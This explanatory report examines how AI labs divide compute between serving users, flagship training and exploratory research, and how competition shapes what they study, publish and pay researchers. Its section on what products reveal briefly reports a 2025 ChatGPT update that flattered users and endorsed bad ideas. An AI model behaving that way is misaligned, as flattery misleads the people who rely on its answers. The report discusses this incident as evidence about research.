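Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 is the most detailed public estimate of how a large lab divides its compute. Epoch started from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, and so estimated that the research compute bought in 2024 cost $2 billion in total. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates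 training from research, so Epoch added the two together and got $5 billion for research and development.

Next, Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The low ends give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, though it is unlikely that all three inputs were at the same extreme. For the other models, Epoch estimated how many calculations the training had needed and converted that into a cost. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, only a tenth of the spending on research and development compute.

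The investor documents were from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The total for research and development also assumes that OpenAI was spreading the research costs over two years. If it was spreading them over three, the total would be $6 billion.

Only part of the other 90% was exploration. Besides basic research, it included experiments to prepare for flagship runs, the generation of training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate can't separate these uses.

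*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts. Final runs accounted for about 12% of spending on research and development compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Their share of the actual calculation is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

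More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 computing use at roughly half research and development and half inference. Anthropic's share offering provided better figures for two half-years, although Tom's Hardware estimated the ones for free use and research.

| Lab and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
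|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | About 74%, including 7% for final training runs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Up to 49%, including 5% for free use | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 34%, including 7% for free use | At least 66% |

Research can grow even when its share of computing power shrinks. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while inference took a larger share of the total. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but that figure isn't broken down between research and inference.

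The share of Anthropic's computing power that went to users fell while customers wanted more than the company could supply. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its growth had hurt reliability and performance for free users and many subscribers, especially at peak hours. It evidently kept a great deal of computing power for its own work while customers put up with worse service. That work includes employees' everyday use of Claude, however, so the 66% figure overstates research's share by an unknown amount.

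### What happens when demand rises

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 50 to serve users, 30 to train its flagship model and 20 for exploration, which here includes any safety research not tied to the flagship. Demand then grows until serving needs 60 units. The lab protects the flagship run because a delay could let a rival release first. Exploration gets the remaining 10 units, so a 20% increase in compute for serving has cut exploration by half.

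A guaranteed minimum would prevent this, but if the lab promises exploration at least 15 units, it has to take 5 from other work.

| Rule | Serving | Flagship | Exploration | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 60 | 30 | 10 | Half of exploration |
| Floor of 15, customers give way | 55 | 30 | 15 | Revenue from 5 units |
| Floor of 15, flagship gives way | 60 | 25 | 15 | Time: a 100-day run takes 120 days |
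| Floor of 15, lab rents more | 60 | 30 | 15 | The price of 5 extra units |

Suppose a unit used for serving brings in $25 million a month, and renting an extra unit at short notice costs $20 million. The floor then costs $125 million a month in lost revenue or $100 million in rent. A floor of 20 units would double both sums, or lengthen the 100-day run to 150 days. The 15-unit floor costs nothing in months when serving needs 55 units or fewer.

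Labs can rent more compute, but it is expensive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs at about $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. About half of that was for short-term compute, which helped push the company into an operating loss that quarter. These totals don't show whether the extra capacity protected research or went to customers.

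### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told US senators that summer that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team.

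The evidence that the Superalignment team itself did not get 20% is fairly strong, since Leike's signed statement fits what the anonymous sources said. OpenAI's reply is harder to assess. OpenAI originally announced the new team and the compute together, so readers had good reason to connect them. If the pledge covers all safety work, the 20% could include filters and tests that OpenAI would need for its products anyway, and nobody outside the company can check the total without a list of what counts.

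OpenAI also based the pledge on the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised fifth would become a smaller share of its total as it added chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600, or 1.2% of the 2025 figure. The pledge could cover more than that, because "secured" might include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It is also unclear whether the team was due a fifth of that compute throughout the four years or a quarter of the promised amount each year. A lasting minimum has to be set as a share of the lab's current compute, and someone has to publish the figures.

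### The code red at OpenAI

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. OpenAI told teams to put ChatGPT's speed, personalisation and reliability ahead of experimental work, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026).

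Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Several people close to the company said it often refused requests for compute from researchers outside language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

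Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. If these accounts are right, Tworek was refused compute partly because of an ordinary scientific disagreement with the person who controlled it.

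Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that the company had hundreds of bottom-up projects on questions beyond any single product. However, Epoch estimated that all research and development took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Chen could still be right if that share had risen by February, or if he was excluding the compute used to serve users. Even then, he would probably have to count much of the work on language models as foundational, which is defensible because many researchers at OpenAI think language models lead to AGI. But under that definition, foundational research could take most of the compute while researchers who doubt language models get almost none, which was the employees' complaint.

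OpenAI later announced that it would discontinue Sora, and Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, warned staff against "side quests". In November 2026 OpenAI also broke up its robotics team. One person had already told the Financial Times that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

These closures support the employees' account of the company's priorities. They are weaker evidence against Chen, because Sora was a product as well as a research project. Generating video for the public uses a lot of compute, and closing Sora may have freed some of it for other research.

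### Noam Shazeer's compute at Google

Google brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, in 2024 to work on Gemini and other projects. Hindustan Times reports that within two years he wrote to one of his teams that Google had reduced the team's compute and favoured another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026.

The timing suggests that the cut contributed to his decision, but doesn't prove it. It is also impossible to say whether Google chose badly without knowing what the other project was. Google's public defence is a general one. A month before he left, it told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for sending compute to the most important priorities, and that it balances customers' needs with long-term investment in research. A process that allocates compute by priority rather than reputation would sometimes take it away from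 a famous researcher.

Reputation and bargaining power still seem to matter. Goldie says that Google offered her more compute when she was about to leave and start a company. Researchers who can't credibly threaten to leave have less to bargain with. Shazeer moved to a lab whose researchers had complained four months earlier that they couldn't get compute.

### One large bet or many small ones?

The main argument for concentrating compute is that some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the transformer's advantage grows as training runs get larger, and that labs with a great deal of compute developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. A lab that divides its compute equally among fifty teams may leave every team with too little to test its idea. Labs also face deadlines set by competition.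 One former OpenAI employee described a race to have the best model every quarter, in which companies have to concentrate on what they already know how to do.

Epoch's examples show that rich labs produce advances, but not that those labs should concentrate their computing power on a few projects. The transformer came partly from Google Brain, where researchers largely chose their own projects.

The argument for spreading compute across many ideas is that nobody knows in advance which will succeed. Epoch notes that a risk that fails costs more in a larger training run, so the biggest labs may tend to stick to proven methods. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, would be the next frontier, and he left in 2024 to found a company. Later that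 year, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning.

He was right about the direction, though Google and others released reasoning models within months. A rich lab that misses a good idea may lose only the time it takes to copy it from another lab. That makes it tempting to leave exploratory research to others, but if every lab did so, there would be fewer new ideas to copy.

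The interviews also make the case for spreading computing power across many projects look stronger than it is. Dai, Goldie and Antonoglou all run companies that depend on ideas they think Google undervalued. Researchers whose rejected ideas turned out to be bad are also less likely to give interviews about them.

Start-ups somewhat widen the range of research that gets computing power. Goldie says her company has obtained about as much compute as Google offered her to stay. But it had raised $335 million, less than the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs alone in 2024, so a company like hers can test an idea but not at the scale of a flagship model.

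A lab can allocate compute differently at each stage of research. A hundred tests at 0.1% of the flagship's compute use as much as a single test at 10%. While tests are that small, it makes sense to try many ideas, including ones the chief scientist doubts, and to concentrate on a few only when the tests become large. The difficult cases are ideas that have passed a small test and need a much larger one. The OpenAI employees were describing something like this when they said researchers got too little compute to validate their work. The minimum amount of compute reserved for exploration would have to be enough for a few of these larger tests each year. Someone who is not responsible for the flagship's deadline would also have to control it, because otherwise it would be the easiest compute to take when the flagship ran late.

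## Does commercial competition change what is studied and published?

A lab may need to reserve compute for exploratory research because organisations tend to let such research shrink even when nobody wants it to. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explained this tendency by distinguishing exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of familiar ones. Returns from exploitation are more certain, arrive sooner and go to people closer to the work. For example, a team that makes a chatbot faster may see the benefit within a week, while a team that tries a new kind of model may wait three years to learn whether it works, and a different department may benefit if it does.

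Managers learn from the results they can see, so they put more into familiar work. The organisation gets better at it, which makes the next familiar project an even safer choice. March warned that an organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never builds experience with a better one.

He also simulated an organisation of 50 people. Its official beliefs about the world changed as it learned from its best-informed members, while the members gradually adopted the official beliefs. The organisation knew the most in the end when it learned quickly from people who were slow to conform. When everyone conformed quickly, nobody was left who could correct its mistakes.

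### When competition rewards a gamble

Under March's theory, competition can sometimes favor exploration. If being first matters most and there are many competitors, a risky project can be the better choice even if its average result is worse.

Suppose each rival lab is equally likely to score 60 or 80 on some test. A safe project always scores 70. An exploratory project scores 100 one time in five and 40 otherwise, for an average of 52.

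| Number of rivals | Chance that the safe project comes first | Chance that the exploratory project comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 20% |

With three or more rivals, a lab that only wants to win should explore. But the exploratory project comes last 80% of the time, while the safe one comes last only about 6% of the time against four rivals. A lab that mainly fears losing customers and investors by falling behind should therefore choose the safe project. The large labs probably want both to win and to avoid falling behind, so the theory alone doesn't show how competition affects their research. If they have to compete again every few months, though, even a very large prize gives them little reason to take on a project that lasts years.

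### Why some research suits a university better

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when research should move from a university to a firm. In the model, university scientists choose their own projects and methods. A firm can direct its scientists to the most valuable work, but it has to pay them more because they dislike giving up that choice.

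In the paper's example, a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed, and a scientist costs $100,000 a year at a university and $200,000 at a firm. At the last stage, the payoff is so close that wages hardly matter, and the firm's control is worth paying for. After the first stage, the chance of completing the other nine may be only one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million, and the lower cost of university scientists matters more.

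To find where the advantage shifts, suppose also that university scientists choose the useful project two-thirds of the time, while the firm's scientists always work on it.

| Value of a year's work on the project | University's expected gain | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $20,000 | Loss of $20,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $900,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |

The firm would abandon the $180,000 project even though it is worth doing at university wages. Aghion and colleagues show that when a firm owns an idea that could lead either to a quick application or to more basic research, it may likewise put all its scientists on the application, even though the basic research would be worth more at a university.

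This model fits AI only in part, because it includes wages but not the cost of equipment. Hiring a scientist at a university for half what a firm would pay doesn't help if the university can't afford the chips she needs. That is a reason for expensive AI research to move into firms at an earlier stage than the model implies is best for drugs.

Good evidence from biology supports the assumption that scientists will accept less pay for more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist, because the best scientists often get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he excluded academic jobs. His usually quoted estimate is that offers with permission to publish paid about a quarter less.

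Individual scientists varied widely around that average. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some of whom would have given up publishing without extra pay. Those who wanted to advance knowledge asked for more money than those who mainly valued publications for their careers, and more able scientists also asked for more. If AI researchers are similar, a lab that restricts publication must pay more or lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

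### What protected Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of a firm that paid for basic research. Its researchers invented the transistor after managers encouraged two of them to study how electrons behave at the surface of semiconductors. Physics Today explains that AT&T had a regulated monopoly and spent a few pennies of every dollar from long-distance calls on research and development. Managers could count on this money and plan 10 or 20 years ahead, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*.

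AT&T's monopoly paid for its research but also gave the company little reason to introduce inventions quickly. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, found that AT&T often delayed introducing its own inventions so that it could earn enough from older equipment first. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) adds that AT&T adopted some inventions very slowly or not at all. The local telephone companies helped pay for the research until the break-up of the Bell System in the early 1980s.

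Like Bell Labs, Google DeepMind has a rich parent company. In March 2026, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* described Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, as the only head of a major lab who didn't have to worry about costs. But Google has strong competitors in AI, whereas Bell Labs' parent, AT&T, had almost none in telephones. A rich parent protects a lab from running out of money, but a lab with strong competitors still has reasons to keep results from them or to catch up with their products.

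### Publication at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should appear at all. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a current researcher's comment: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

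Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious allegation from some of the scientists, who said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A six-month delay does relatively little harm to science, but if a lab selects papers by whether the results are flattering, the published ones give a distorted picture of its models.

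According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the rules avoid wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This doesn't contradict the scientists, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would have helped its rivals most. The articles on the subject all rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate it.

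Independent figures suggest that publication began to fall before the report. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They think deliberate secrecy may be one reason, but note that DeepMind was also turning from a pure research lab into the home of the Gemini product. That shift would reduce publication even without secrecy, because researchers working on a product write fewer papers.

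Stricter rules may also have led staff to leave DeepMind. Researchers at the data firm Zeki told Fortune (2026) that departures had coincided with the new rules, which may have made the lab less appealing to people who care about research. But 25% of those who left over the previous year went to Anthropic. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted only 62 papers from Anthropic, against 969 from Google DeepMind. Anthropic was younger and much smaller, so the totals aren't a fair measure of openness, but they make it unlikely that most of those who moved there did so to publish more.

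### What companies publish about safety

In the same collection, 16% of company papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on bias almost entirely to universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with risks that arise in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and manipulation. Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy of prioritizing rare catastrophes over everyday harm.

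However, the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. If a subject gets little attention everywhere, commercial incentives can't be the main reason. The differences between individual topics are more informative. The percentages here are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
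| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, and about medicine and misinformation less than half as often. This fits a commercial explanation, since customers notice errors and may stop paying, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. But the numbers are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so a few misclassified papers would change them. They also leave out research the companies did not publish.

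Safety research has also changed across the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and controlling models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The shift followed the spread of chatbots, so the labs' products have probably influenced what researchers outside the labs study. This need not be a loss, since far fewer people used these systems in 2020, so there were fewer failures to investigate.

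### FAIR and the choice of problems

Yann LeCun set up Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) in 2013. It published most of its work and released PyTorch, software that much of the field now uses to build models. Like Bell Labs, FAIR depended on the profits of a large and secure business.

In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work after its Llama 4 models disappointed, and began an expensive hiring campaign. In August Alexandr Wang, the new head of Meta's AI division, told staff that FAIR's ideas would feed into the large training runs of TBD Lab, the team building Meta's main models. In October, Axios reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs across FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams but sparing TBD Lab. Wang said that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make decisions. The Information reported the same month that Meta had added a review step before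 FAIR could publish, which had angered LeCun.

LeCun announced in November that he was leaving. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves so they can predict the results of actions. The company raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

Meta clearly moved people and authority towards its next product. Whether it gave up better science for money is less clear, because LeCun had argued for years that language models were a dead end, and a company that disagreed with him could reasonably stop funding research into an alternative. Meta also kept FAIR, and it didn't say how many of the 600 jobs it cut were there.

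Investors then paid for the research that Meta was less interested in. March noted that individuals, organisations and whole societies each have to balance exploration and exploitation. A field can explore widely while each lab concentrates on one approach, as long as researchers can leave and find money elsewhere. But LeCun is one of the most famous scientists in AI, and a junior researcher with an equally good idea would probably not have raised $1 billion.

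Google has also argued about whether to put science or profit first. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and that he had made a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies denied that he neglected the business. When he gave up running the lab in August 2026, senior leaders in Google's cloud division welcomed a successor they expected to be more interested in products (The Indian Express, *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*). Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out and that he had got little satisfaction from being a technology executive (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026).

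Some engineers thought DeepMind had paid too little attention to the market. Three of them told Fortune (2026) that the flagship Gemini model was late because the company had not prioritized coding. Customers wanted coding more than any other use of AI at the time, so the engineers believed more commercial pressure would have produced a better model.

### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

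A lab that sells AI has a stake in what economists find about AI and jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 and later joined the evaluation nonprofit METR. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Wired reported the message in December 2025 and cited four people who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy.

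OpenAI rejected this. It said the team does rigorous work on both the disruption AI may cause and its benefits, and that the company had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he said that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it has to build solutions and not only publish research on the problems.

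Cunningham worked on the team, so his account is good evidence of the pressure he experienced. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed any particular result, because neither he nor Wired's sources publicly identified a finished study that the company had refused to release. OpenAI has also published findings that did not suit it. In the month Cunningham left, it released GDPval, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, on which a model from Anthropic did best. But a rival's good score may be easier to publish than a forecast of mass unemployment. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by announcing each study before it had the results, so that outsiders would notice if one never appeared.

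Contracts can make it harder to find out what a lab has withheld. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that forbids staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifelong part for new recruits but left existing contracts unchanged. British law voids such clauses where they would prevent protected whistleblowing, but disclosing that a paper was held back for commercial reasons would not necessarily qualify.

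### What commercial labs add to science

Commercial labs run experiments that universities can't afford, and even the smaller tests before a flagship training run can cost more than a university department could raise. The companies' papers are also influential, averaging 78 citations each in the collection assembled by Strauss and colleagues, compared with 22 for university papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since famous products attract them too. Companies also often build on ideas that universities developed first. Still, if commercial AI research were banned, much of it would not be done, because nobody else would pay for it.

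Products also reveal failures that laboratory tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. When the public complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong. Without millions of users, researchers might have taken much longer to learn how serious the problem was. But OpenAI thought the product had also contributed to the problem, through training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

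Outside researchers rarely see this kind of evidence. The companies hold the records of conversations, and Strauss and colleagues argue that they have good reason to keep those records private because they fear lawsuits and competition. Anthropic built Clio, a tool for studying patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy, but at the time of their study it covered only Anthropic's own app, not the products that businesses build on Claude. The scientific value of having so many users therefore depends on how much the companies choose to report.

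Labs still give away major scientific results. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026, Fortune reported that DeepMind had published predictions for the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome. DeepMind was more cautious with AlphaFold 3, which is useful for designing drugs. It described the system in a journal in May 2024 but withheld the code, then released it for academic use six months later, after many scientists objected. By then Hassabis was also running Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

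OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, all written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so they remain claims until mathematicians have checked them. If the results hold up, the release will be a large contribution to mathematics, but other AI researchers will not learn from it how to build the model.

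In all these cases, the labs shared discoveries made using AI more freely than methods for improving AI. Publishing protein structures and theorems brings a lab prestige and does little harm to its position in its main market, but a better training method could help a rival within months.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

Some AI research could help people do harm if it is published, such as a paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards or make a model better at designing weapons. In computer security, publishing a flaw usually helps defenders, because they can fix the software. In a 2020 paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned that this may not be true for AI, since society can't fix people's tendency to believe convincing lies.

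Openness can also make AI safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 San Francisco meeting on openness and AI safety, argues that safety depends on the whole system around a model. The people who build these systems need tools and knowledge from outside their own company. A lab that keeps its safety methods secret may prevent copying but leave everyone else's products more dangerous.

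OpenAI has cited both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy. In 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 it withheld the size, design and training data of GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders had no way to tell how much each of these reasons had counted.

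The best test of a safety justification is whether the withheld information would help someone do harm. A study showing that Gemini is worse than a competitor's model wouldn't, so if DeepMind blocked such studies, safety can't be the reason. A lab worried about danger would also normally share the work in confidence with governments, outside testers and even rivals' safety teams, while a lab worried about competition would hide it from rivals above all. A fixed six-month wait looks commercial, because dangers don't end on a set date. But this evidence is weaker, since security researchers also use fixed delays to give companies time to fix a flaw.

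Labs often have both commercial and safety motives for withholding research that makes models more capable. Publishing a cheaper training method, for example, helps competitors and may also speed up a dangerous race. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, and the researchers involved may not be able to either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of the labs' safety and security practices. An assessor who could read the withheld papers in confidence could at least say how many contained anything dangerous.

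### How strong the evidence is

Researchers have measured the fall in DeepMind's published output, the low number of papers on harm in everyday use and the shift towards research on attacking and defending chatbots, but none of these measurements isolates competition as the cause. The pay difference Stern found is the most carefully identified effect, but he measured it among biologists.

The claims that DeepMind blocked unflattering papers and that OpenAI discouraged bad economic news are based on testimony, and the companies dispute its implications. The testimony is credible enough to justify asking for records of which studies the labs started and which they published.

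The claim that competition has slowed AI science as a whole is still conjecture. Testing it would require knowing which ideas the labs would have pursued without competition and how much money they would have had. Competition has probably narrowed what individual labs study and made them more secretive about methods. It has also brought in money for a great deal of research that would otherwise not exist.

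## Why are so few researchers paid so much, and how do labs win them?

Secrecy about methods makes the people who know them more valuable. Once a lab stops publishing how it trains its models, the easiest lawful way for a rival to find out is to hire someone who trained them.

### How few people are there?

Aaron Sines, who recruits AI staff for the agency Razoroo, estimates that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can develop and deploy a large general-purpose model, according to *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. This is an informed guess, and recruiters benefit when employers believe candidates are scarce.

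The count seems to depend heavily on what "experience" means. The data firm Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies, and Sines's estimate is roughly 5% to 10% of that number. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 credited more than 3,000 contributors to that family of models, though most of them presumably worked on one part of it and could not have run the whole project. An estimate of 2,000 is therefore too low if experience means having taken part in a flagship training run, but even 1,000 could be too high if it means being able to lead one.

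Much of what these researchers know is about failure. They remember which training data a team threw out, which promising experiments did nothing at a larger scale, and what they would change next time. Papers seldom include this, and code doesn't explain it. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) adds that the most sought-after researchers can also persuade other good scientists to follow them, and bring judgement about which ideas to pursue.

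Higher pay can't quickly produce more of these researchers. They learn by working on very large training runs, but each lab does only a few of those and universities can't afford any. Courses can't give anyone the experience of rescuing a failing run on tens of thousands of chips, though they can help with the general shortage of AI workers. The consultancy Bain expects that shortage to leave the United States with fewer than 645,000 people for more than 1.3 million jobs in 2027.

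### What one researcher could be worth

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute. A new researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive, perhaps by talking colleagues out of hopeless experiments, is worth $100 million a year to the lab. The $10 billion is hypothetical, but Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was on roughly that scale.

The same person would be worth much less to an employer with less compute.

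| Invented employer | Research compute per year | Value of a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lab | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Second lab | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Start-up | $200 million | $2 million |
| University department | $5 million | $50,000 |

If all four want her, the largest lab has to offer a little over $50 million, because the second lab could rationally pay up to that. If the second lab drops out, the largest lab only has to beat the start-up's limit of $2 million. Her pay therefore depends on how many rich employers are bidding as well as on her ability, and one more determined bidder can raise it sharply.

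The example leaves out several complications. Researchers work in teams, and if 20 people produced the improvement, an equal split would be $5 million each. But if losing any one of them would have made the work fail, each can claim to be worth the full $100 million, and the lab can't pay all 20 that much. The lab also has to make its offer before it knows the result, and a one-in-ten chance of the improvement is worth $10 million. Even afterwards, managers may not know what would have happened without her. If the next-best candidate would have improved productivity by 0.9%, hiring her instead adds only $10 million.

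A lab may pay a researcher more than her work is worth to it, because hiring her keeps her from working for a rival. This can make sense for the company, but science gains nothing if she would have done the same work elsewhere.

### Meta's campaign of 2025

Meta became that extra bidder in the summer of 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, contacted researchers himself. He argued that hundreds or thousands of people can divide up the work of improving Instagram, but superintelligence research needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads. If he is right, it makes sense to pay a few people enormous sums instead of hiring many more at ordinary rates.

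In June, Meta hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reports followed within days that four more OpenAI researchers were joining. Meta launched its Superintelligence Labs on 30 June.

Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and even more in yearly pay. People at Meta replied that he was exaggerating by presenting such sums as normal, and Beyer said he had not received a $100 million bonus. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman was talking about offers to some people, Meta about what was typical, and Beyer about himself. Altman also had a reason to publicise the largest figures, since they made people who left look greedy and people who stayed look loyal. Meta probably made a few offers that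 large, but nobody has published a contract that would settle it.

Ruoming Pang led the team that built Apple's foundation models, the general models behind its AI features. Meta reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years. Spread over four years, that would be about $50 million a year. Headlines often compare packages like this with one-off bonuses or annual salaries, although a recruit may have to stay for years to collect the full amount.

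Pang accepted, and at least three colleagues followed him to Meta. Others left Apple for OpenAI, xAI and Cohere. About a dozen important AI researchers and engineers left Apple during 2025, while Pang's core team had only 50 to 60 people. Apple also changed its management structure so that most of the researchers no longer reported directly to one person.

Few AI staff earn anything like Pang's reported package. Tom's Hardware reported in *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* that Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, claimed Meta was paying more than $2 million a year and still losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic. He had heard of three cases that week. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so Das was not a neutral observer, and three cases are weak evidence about a company of Meta's size.

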